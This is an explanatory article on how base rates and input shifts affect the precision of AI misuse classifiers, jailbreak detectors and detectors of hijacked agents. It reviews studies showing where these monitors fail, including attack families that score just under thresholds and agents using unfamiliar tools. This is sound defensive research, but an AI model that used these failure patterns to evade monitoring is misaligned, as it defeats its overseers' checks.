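This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flag is right, which are easier to work with:

odds that a flag is right = odds of misuse × (recall/FPR).

The odds of misuse, b/(1 − b), depend only on the traffic. The ratio of recall to FPR is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a misuse exchange than a harmless one. The example classifier, with a d' of 3 and a threshold of 3.09, has a recall of 46% and an FPR of 0.1%, so its likelihood ratio is about 464.

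| Base rate | Odds that a flag is right | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 464 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.7 to 1 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.46 to 1 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 to 1 | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0046 to 1 | 0.5% |

The AUROC is 0.983 in every row. At the lowest base rate, ten million exchanges contain 100 cases of misuse. The classifier flags about 46 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so a reviewer would open more than 200 false alarms for every real case.

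Higher recall would barely raise precision. With an FPR of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000 even at 100% recall, so precision at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 cannot exceed 1%. A threshold of 3.72 would raise precision to 2.3% but cut recall by about half.

Precision is an average over all flags, and the probability of misuse varies widely among them. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an exchange that scores exactly 3.09 has an 11% chance of being misuse, while one that scores 4.5 has an 89% chance. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will therefore find misuse at a rate well above the 32% average at first, and well below it later.

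The base rate also affects how likely an unflagged exchange is to be harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.95% of the exchanges the example classifier lets through are harmless, even though it misses more than half of all misuse. That is only slightly higher than the 99.9% of all exchanges that are harmless.

### The base-rate fallacy

People often ignore the base rate and treat recall, or one minus the FPR, as the chance that a flag is right. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they had also noticed their colleagues tended to confuse how often people with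 a diagnosis show a certain sign with how often people who show that sign have the diagnosis.

In 1978, Casscells and two co-authors asked 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 senior physicians at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease in the question affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test had a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 18% gave the right answer, about 2%. The question didn't state the test's recall, but that can't justify a higher answer, because 2% assumes perfect recall and lower recall would reduce precision.

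Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan gave 98 students of data science or machine learning the same problem, rewritten as an algorithm that looks for lions in photographs, and reported the results in Communications of the ACM. They stated the recall and made the question multiple choice. This time 39% were right, and 32% chose 95%, which is one minus the FPR. Multiple choice makes guessing easier, so the 39% is not strictly comparable with the earlier result. Still, most of these students were learning to build classifiers and could not work out how likely a positive result was to be correct.

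Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought the argument into computer security. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Counting ten records as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, its precision is about 67%, and at 70% recall it is still 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%.

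Axelsson concluded that the FPR limits the usefulness of such a detector much more than recall does. Several of the published detectors he compared had FPRs between 10 and 1,000 times too high for his network, though the best came close to what it needed. He had weaker evidence for how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, who seemed to stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because computers would produce more data every year while intrusions would probably not increase as fast. An AI service faces the same problem if its legitimate use grows faster than its misuse.

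Police in Cardiff ran into the problem in 2017, when they scanned crowds at a football final with face-recognition software. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly. It wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the faces, but its precision was 7%. The figures don't include the wanted people it missed, so they can't be used to calculate its recall.

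Evaluations of AI monitors often use test sets with a far higher share of attacks than an operator would meet, which hides how much precision falls when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also built several detectors, including a simple statistical model that used which tools an agent had called and features such as session length. This model had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. On its own test set, half of which was attacks, those rates give a precision of about 80%. At the same recall and FPR, precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were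 attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

Another of their detectors read the full text of each session and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. With a sample of that size, the true FPR could still be about 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would then be only about 15%, so the absence of false alarms on a test set of ordinary size is weak evidence of high precision when misuse is rare.

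### Five ways for precision to fall or rise

The calculations so far assume that recall and the FPR stay as they were in testing. That assumption holds for a base-rate shift, in which misuse becomes rarer or more common and nothing else changes. In an input shift, the kinds of harmless exchanges, misuse or both change, and so do their scores. The following table shows how several changes affect the example classifier, starting from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and keeping the threshold at 3.09.

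| Change | FPR | Recall | AUROC | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 46% | 0.983 | 0.15% | 32% |
| Misuse becomes 100 times rarer | 0.10% | 46% | 0.983 | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.48% | 66% | 0.983 | 0.55% | 12% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 0.48% | 46% | 0.961 | 0.53% | 9% |
| Only misuse scores fall by 0.5 | 0.10% | 28% | 0.961 | 0.13% | 22% |

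Recall, the FPR and the AUROC stay the same under a base-rate shift because they don't depend on the number of inputs in each class. Only precision and the flag rate change, and the flag rate changes much less. When misuse becomes a hundred times rarer, the number of flags in the operator's logs falls by about a third, while the share of flags that are correct falls from 32% to 0.5%. The classifier has not deteriorated, but its threshold is now too low under the cost rule.

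All scores might rise by the same amount if a developer added a safety notice full of alarming words to every conversation, or updated the model whose activations a probe uses. The gap between the classes doesn't change, so neither do d' and the AUROC. The criterion drops from 1.59 to 1.09, so the classifier catches more misuse, but the FPR rises almost fivefold and precision falls to 12%. An evaluation that reported only the AUROC would miss this problem. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores every figure in the first row.

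Scores for harmless traffic might rise while scores for misuse stay the same, for example if a drug company became a customer and its chemists asked about toxicity. AUROC then falls only from 0.983 to 0.961, but precision falls from 32% to 9%. Raising the threshold to 3.59 brings the FPR back to 0.1%, but recall falls to 28% and precision recovers only to 22%, because the two classes' scores are now closer together and moving the threshold doesn't change that.

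When the kind of misuse changes, recall changes but the FPR stays the same. In the last row of the table, people who misuse the model have found wordings that score 0.5 lower. The AUROC is 0.961, the same as when only harmless scores rise, but here the classifier interrupts harmless users as often as before and misses 72% of misuse instead of 54%. The flag rate falls slightly, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

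Axelsson found this pattern in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors organised for DARPA, the US military research agency. When the organisers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, recall fell sharply, but the number of false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the organisers had changed the attacks but not the background traffic. If he was right, the evaluation did not test whether the FPR would stay steady on unfamiliar harmless traffic.

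An operator cannot tell from a fall in precision alone what caused it. If misuse scores fell by a full point, precision would be 12%, the same as if all scores rose by 0.5, but recall would be 14% in the first case and 66% in the second. The operator should raise the threshold in the second case, but doing so in the first would only make the classifier miss even more misuse.

Precision can also change when the developer redefines misuse, even if the traffic and scores stay the same. Suppose the example classifier screens a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are misuse. It correctly flags 464 and wrongly flags about 1,000. The developer then adopts a stricter policy under which another 2,000 exchanges, mostly detailed questions about pathogens, count as misuse. If the classifier had already flagged 500 of them, those false alarms become correct flags. Precision doubles from 32% to 66% and the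 FPR halves to 0.05%, while recall falls from 46% to 32% because there is now three times as much misuse. The flag rate doesn't change, since the classifier flags the same exchanges.

### Recall and the FPR are averages over a population

Doctors learned about input shifts from diagnostic tests that worked well in early studies and then disappointed. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, argued that a study needs a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people, or the test will look better than it is. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. They thought better-designed studies might have prevented the early optimism about both.

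Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. In one invented study, of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and an FPR of 3%. In another, of the general population, it has a recall of 72% and an FPR of 8%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection. By the odds formula, a positive result has a 78% chance of being right with the hospital figures (odds of 1/9 × 32) and a 50% chance with the population figures (1/9 × 9). Both calculations use the correct base rate, so the whole difference comes from the choice of people in each study.

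Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the boundary between sick and healthy. A hospital study of severe cases and obviously unaffected controls contains few such people, so the test makes fewer mistakes there. Test performance can also vary between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite research on an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 for people with high blood pressure and 17.0 for those with lower blood pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be right 30% of the time in the first group and 65% of the time in the second.

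A misuse classifier's FPR is likewise an average over every kind of harmless input, weighted by how common each kind is. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues built wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless half of the test set, so the overall FPR was 19%. With attacks at 2% of sessions, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The detector's error rate on each kind of session is the same in both cases, so this threefold difference comes from the mix alone. A developer who chooses the mix by hand therefore partly determines the measured precision.

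Collecting misuse and harmless examples separately, which is standard for these classifiers, makes the problem worse. This distorts recall and the FPR unless each set is a fair sample of its class. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that medical studies designed this way tend to pick subjects whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. A developer who uses blunt requests for weapons as the misuse examples and requests for recipes and holiday plans as the harmless ones makes the same mistake as the ear, nose and throat study.

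The spectrum effect also limits how much a cascade can improve precision. Suppose a second classifier, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, checks everything that the example classifier flags at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The odds that a flag is right are 0.46 to 1 after the first stage. Multiplying them by 90, the second classifier's ratio of recall to FPR, gives 42 to 1, a precision of 98%. But the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones the first classifier mistook for dangerous, and the second will probably make the same mistake on more than 1% of them. If its FPR on these exchanges is 20%, the final precision is 68%.

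A pure base-rate shift may be fairly uncommon, because events that change the amount of misuse usually change the kind of misuse too. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population in which the average level of a trait, such as blood sugar, gradually fell. As the disease became rarer, a larger share of the remaining patients lay close to the boundary, so recall fell along with the base rate. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, which found a statistically significant link between the base rate and either recall or the FPR in about a third of them. Similarly, a crackdown on misuse that drives away careless offenders lowers the base rate and leaves those who disguise their requests best. An operator who put the lower base rate into the formula but kept the old recall would still overestimate precision.

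### When a shift changes which classifier is better

When only the base rate shifts and thresholds stay fixed, the classifier with higher precision in testing also has higher precision in use, even if neither matches its test figures. The shift multiplies the odds that a flag is right by the same factor for both classifiers, so the one with the higher ratio of recall to FPR has the higher precision at every base rate. Recall and FPR don't change, so the classifiers also keep their order on those measures.

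The guarantee does not extend to measures that combine both kinds of error. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has a likelihood ratio of 90, compared with 464 for the example classifier, so its precision is lower at every base rate. On a balanced test set, it still has a higher F1 score, 0.94 against 0.63, because its recall is higher. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its F1 falls to 0.15 and the example classifier's falls to 0.38. A ranking by total cost of errors can reverse in the same way, since false alarms account for more of the total as misuse becomes rarer.

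An input shift can even change which of two classifiers is more precise, because it can affect one more than the other. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of 40% and an FPR of 0.2%. Its likelihood ratio is 200, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 its precision is 17%, against 32% for the example classifier. When chemists start using the service, the example classifier's FPR rises to 0.48%, but the second classifier's rises only to 0.25% because its training data included chemists' questions. Precision is now 9% for the example classifier and 14% for the second. Reweighting the original test results could not have predicted this, because the original test contained no chemists. Abbasi and colleagues observed reversals of this kind when agents began to use tools that were absent from the detectors' training data.

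### Comparing precision across test sets

Precision depends on the base rate, so every summary metric calculated from it does too. The most common is the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. For a classifier that scores at random, the AUPRC equals the base rate. For the example classifier, it is about 0.98 on a balanced test set, 0.38 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.04 at 1 in 100,000. A much weaker classifier, with a d' of 2, would reach 0.92 on a balanced set. A reader who compared that 0.92 in one publication with the example classifier's 0.38 in another would pick the weaker classifier.

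The same problem arises when an operator tracks a single classifier over time. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) show that the AUPRC of a fraud detector fell over a period when fraud became rarer. They could not tell from the AUPRC alone whether the detector had got worse. They note that in some applications the share of positive cases can change tenfold from one day to the next.

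Their solution is to calculate what precision would have been at an agreed reference base rate. If the test set has base rate b and the reference is r, the corrected precision is

correct flags/(correct flags + w × false flags), where w = b(1 − r)/(r(1 − b)).

The weight w is the ratio of harmless inputs to misuse at the reference rate, divided by the same ratio in the test set. On a balanced test set of 200 exchanges, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% FPR raises 90 correct flags and one false alarm. At a reference rate of 1 in 100, w is 99, so the false alarm counts as 99 and the corrected precision is 90/(90 + 99), or 48%, compared with a raw precision of 99%. At a reference rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected precision is 8%. Applying the correction at every threshold gives a corrected AUPRC.

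Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit-card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. The older method was to discard examples at random until the classes had the desired proportions, calculate the metric, and repeat this many times. The formula gave nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 such runs, and it uses all the data. Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks in an earlier version of their study, and the resulting uncertainty interval at a 2% attack rate was almost two and a half times as wide as the interval from weighting.

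The corrected precision is unreliable when the test produced few false alarms. In the example above, the 8% depends on a single false alarm. Two would have given about 4%, and chance could easily have produced either result. The formula also assumes that recall and the FPR will be the same in the new setting, so it does not account for an input shift.

The choice of reference rate can change which model ranks first. Siblini and colleagues compared how metrics ranked models on more than 600 public datasets. The rankings mostly agreed when the classes were fairly balanced, but often disagreed on four datasets with under 1% positive cases. On those four, metrics corrected to a reference rate of 50% ranked the models more like AUROC than like the uncorrected versions, because a 50% reference gives each false alarm so little weight that the metric loses its emphasis on them. For a misuse classifier,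 a sensible reference is the operator's best estimate of the base rate in live traffic, or several values if the estimate is rough.

Researchers disagree about whether the AUPRC is preferable to the AUROC. Siblini and colleagues favour precision-based metrics when the class of interest is rare, because in their view the AUROC gives too little weight to false alarms, which annoy users and waste effort. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues found 424 publications claiming that the AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

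McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is also wrong. They show that both metrics are averages of the FPR, taken over thresholds placed at the score of each misuse input:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (FPR/flag rate).

Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to high thresholds, where the classifier flags few inputs. For the example classifier at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a given FPR counts about 200 times as much at a threshold of 3.72 as at 1.50. McDermott and colleagues also proved that when a harmless input scores just above a misuse input, swapping the two improves the AUROC by the same amount wherever they are on the scale, but improves the AUPRC more when their scores are high. They conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive class is. They recommend the AUROC when nobody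 knows yet how the classifier will be used, or when misses are very harmful, and the AUPRC when false alarms are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

McDermott and colleagues' advice fits misuse classifiers badly. They favour the AUROC when misses do great harm, because operators who fear misses will set a low threshold, as in cancer screening, so mistakes among low scores matter most. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could do extreme harm, but misuse is so rare that operators have to limit false positives to around 0.1%, which keeps the threshold high however much they fear a miss. The AUROC barely reflects performance at such high thresholds. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity does not by itself make the AUPRC the better metric. In this field, though, rarity is a large part of why operators use high thresholds, so the popular advice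 to use the AUPRC for rare classes often leads to a reasonable choice, though for a reason its supporters have not spelled out.

Their objection about fairness is harder to answer. They prove that if positive cases are rare enough in one group compared with another, the correction that most improves the AUPRC will be within the group with the higher base rate. The proof assumes that scores in the low-rate group are accurate probabilities. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1% in the two groups, they repeatedly made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the scores and kept the best one. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the effect was weaker, and it was mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

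The groups in their paper are groups of people, but the proof applies to any division of the inputs. If one classifier screens for both hacking and biological weapons, and misuse is much more common in hacking, then a developer who selects versions by AUPRC may improve detection of hacking while making detection of biological misuse worse. Calculating the metric separately for each field avoids this. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC together with a corrected AUPRC and the precision at a fixed threshold, for several stated base rates. They also ask for the FPR on each kind of harmless input, which lets an operator with a different mix of customers recalculate the precision for their own traffic.

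## Experiments that move trained detectors to new traffic

An operator can recalculate precision this way only for kinds of traffic that the original test contained. In three studies published in 2026, researchers took detectors built on one collection of prompts or agent sessions and measured how well they worked on another.

Detectors can fail on new traffic in two ways. In a threshold failure, misuse still scores higher than harmless traffic but the threshold is in the wrong place, so moving it restores performance. In a ranking failure, so many harmless inputs score higher than misuse that no threshold gives both a tolerable FPR and useful recall.

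In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with an updated release while leaving the probe, the threshold and the prompts unchanged. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so the probes still ranked prompts as well as before, and the failures came almost entirely from the thresholds. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the FPR back to its target. The results are less clear-cut when the traffic changes instead of the model.

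### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Four of the detectors read the internals of the model they protect, including a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, HiddenDetect and GradSafe. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match a pattern associated with refusals. GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change if it trained on the prompt, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. A baseline detector reads only the text and measures its perplexity, or how improbable the words are according to a language model.

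The remaining detector is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a bank of reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, it ranks the references from nearest to farthest from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. This average rises when malicious references rank ahead of those harmless ones. With k = 3, if the three nearest references are all harmless, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 2. If the order is harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious, harmless, the harmless ranks are 1, 3 and 6, and the average is 3.33. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags any prompt whose sequence of averages across layers is unusual.

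Zhang and colleagues tested the jailbreak detector MTK on equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts. They reported that on Llama 2 it caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on ordinary harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions such as a question about how hardwood differs from softwood. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On 500 harmless prompts typed by real people, taken from ToxicChat, its FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model.

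The other detectors also produced many false positives on ToxicChat. The probe's FPR was 12.4% to 19.8%, GradSafe's 7.8% to 30.4%, and the perplexity baseline's 12.2% to 17.4%. HiddenDetect's was lower, at 2.6% to 9.8%, but it caught very few attacks on two of the models. On WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget.

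A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, because only ten of them lie above it. By the study's calculation, chance alone could push the true FPR to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher than that. When MTK's threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat, the FPR on ToxicChat was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly.

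These results do not refute the figures that Zhang and colleagues published. Their main evaluation also used ToxicChat prompts, and they described calibrating on part of that data, but the released software lacks the step that sets the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat the calibration exactly. The experiment shows what results an operator would get by setting the threshold on a convenient public collection of instructions.

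Setting the threshold using about 1,000 real-user prompts brought the FPR back to roughly 5% but lowered recall considerably. The table below gives results for the probe on Llama 2, with recall averaged over twelve attack families. The precision in the last column assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Threshold set on | FPR on ToxicChat | Average recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 5% budget | 19.8% | 95.4% | 0.5% |
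| ToxicChat, 5% budget | 4.0% | 70.5% | 1.7% |
| ToxicChat, 1% budget | 1.2% | 36.3% | 2.9% |

In the first row, the probe reached 95.4% recall only by flagging almost a fifth of harmless prompts. A developer who measured FPR on Dolly and recall on attacks would have reported an FPR of about 5% and a recall of about 95%, a combination the probe never achieved on real prompts. Even after recalibration, precision stays below 3%.

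At a 1% budget, the highest average recall of any detector that reads model internals was 41.6%, from the probe on Llama 3. On that model, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but its recall was only 17.4%. For MTK on Llama 2, tightening the budget did not improve measured precision, because recall fell by a larger factor (from 57.0% to 12.5%) than the FPR did (from 5.4% to 1.4%). The 1.4% represents only seven wrongly flagged prompts, so the true precision may have risen or fallen slightly.

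### Recall by attack family

Performance differs greatly between attack families, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the following table gives MTK's AUROC, then its recall at a 5% budget with thresholds set on ToxicChat. The family names are the labels researchers use.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
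| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

MTK's AUROC is a poor guide to its recall here. AUROC is almost the same for SAA on Llama 3 (0.918), DrAttack on Llama 2 (0.922) and AutoDAN on Mistral (0.925), but recall is 0.2% (one prompt out of 500), 58.4% and 10.8%, respectively. An operator also cannot assume that attack families that are hard to detect on one model will be hard to detect on another. MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral and missed nearly all AutoDAN prompts there, while on Llama 3 it did the reverse.

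If scores followed the standard model of two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would give a recall of about 55% at the FPR that MTK had on Llama 3. SAA scores instead cluster tightly just below the threshold.

On Llama 2, MTK's recall for SAA jumps from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. The AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts outscore an SAA prompt. If the SAA prompts all have nearly the same score, about 5.8% of harmless prompts exceed that score. A threshold that flags 5.4% of harmless prompts is then just above most of the SAA scores and misses most of the attacks, while one that flags 7.6% is below them all and catches every attack. In the test set, moving from the first threshold to the second flags 11 more harmless prompts (38 instead of 27, out of 500) and 443 more attacks.

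When the threshold is near such a cluster, the measured recall depends partly on which harmless prompts were sampled for calibration. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the true FPR of a 5% threshold has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a different sample might have produced a threshold that caught most of the SAA prompts. On Llama 3, the cluster is further below the threshold, at about the 8% point, and Tehabsim and colleagues describe the miss there as stable.

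The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which might by itself explain why they score alike. The researchers therefore built 850 SAA prompts, each with a different request. Recall was 11.2% on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, much as before. MTK caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3 when they came without the part that SAA adds, so the requests themselves were not hard to recognise.

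In 11 of the 16 pairings of the four internal detectors with the four models, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20%. Tehabsim and colleagues call these operating-point failures, as distinct from ranking failures. HiddenDetect had a ranking failure on Llama 3, where its AUROC for SAA was 0.090, so harmless prompts usually scored higher than the attacks.

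That distinction is useful, but it could mislead an operator into thinking that a better threshold would solve the problem. MTK would have to flag around 8% of harmless prompts to catch SAA on Llama 3. No threshold works for an operator who can flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, because too many of them score higher than the attacks. The AUROC looks good because the attacks outscore the other 92%, which an operator would never flag. This is still a ranking failure in the terms used for the probes of Shire and Kim, but it is confined to the highest scores.

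The perplexity baseline had the opposite strengths. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-positive budget, but its average recall over all families was at most 17.1%. An operator could combine it with an internal detector, but the two would have to share the false-positive budget.

### What the reference examples change

MTK compares each new prompt with its bank of references, so its recall depends on what is in the bank. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks at random, keeping the test prompts and everything else fixed. On Mistral, recall for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bank, while the AUROC over all families stayed fairly steady. The published software uses one fixed random draw for each model. That draw ranked first of about 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about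 why it ranked so high, but a typical draw would probably do somewhat worse.

To test whether particular references cause particular misses, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA and set the threshold again. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. The figures are averages over three banks.

| Model | SAA recall: original bank | SAA recall: control | SAA recall: SAA-like references | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like references |
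|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references raised recall for SAA from nearly zero to 100%, but recall for the other eleven families fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points. On Llama 2, recall for the other families fell no more than it did in the control. On Mistral, recall for SAA dropped, and recall for the other families fell to less than a quarter of its original level.

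MTK's design explains why this can happen. Its outlier detector flags prompts whose neighbours differ from those of harmless prompts, whether or not those neighbours are malicious. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references among their neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did. Adding SAA-like references gave SAA prompts malicious neighbours, but it also changed the neighbours of all other prompts. A developer who patches such a detector after discovering a new attack therefore needs to measure recall again for every attack family.

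The study has important limits. It used four small chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These detectors depend on the activations of the model they read, so the family results may be a poor guide to current systems. The researchers used their own adaptation of GradSafe on every model except Llama 2, and they also adapted HiddenDetect, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the detectors. Three of the twelve families contain only 19 to 44 prompts but count as much in the average as families of 500. Recall also measures how many attack prompts were detected, rather than how much harm was prevented. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

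### Agents that use unfamiliar tools

Unlike a prompt detector, a detector of hijacked agents may have to work on agents that have started using new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how this change affected several detectors, including the simple one that had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks.

The researchers trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five domains: e-mail, banking, web, coding and medicine. The domains share none of their 103 tools. One detector, a logistic regression, uses only ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of the session. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 also uses the number of times the agent called each tool. A third is a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks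 in the training data and never adjusted it on test data.

They then hid the names of a growing share of tools at test time, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown, and left the sessions otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
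| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reverses as the share of tool calls involving known tools falls from 100% to zero, with the neural network going from best to worst. The curves cross when that share is between 48% and 78%, so a customer who replaces half of an agent's tools could lose the advantage of the more elaborate detectors.

The FPR rises because of how a logistic regression handles tools that the agent never called. The model rescales each feature by subtracting the training average and dividing by the spread. It then multiplies each rescaled feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the log odds of an attack. An uncalled tool has a rescaled value below zero, because zero calls is below average. If that tool appeared mostly in harmless training sessions, its weight is also negative, so the product is positive and raises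 the score.

In a normal session the agent calls some known tools, which offset the contributions of the tools it doesn't call. If it calls none, those contributions add up to the same fixed amount for every session. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one domain at a time, together with its tools, this amount was between 1.65 and 1.90, enough to multiply the odds of an attack by about five to seven. This pushes both harmless and hijacked sessions toward the threshold. Only 10.7% to 15.0% of training sessions had a contribution that high from their tools.

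Adding the same amount to every score cannot change how the detector ranks sessions, so the reversal has another cause. With the tool counts constant, only the behavioural features distinguish one session from another. The combined detector learned its weights for those features together with the tool counts, and without the counts those weights work less well than the behaviour-only detector's. The neural network has a more severe problem, because it represents every unknown tool by a list of numbers that it never learned, as its training data contained no unknown tools.

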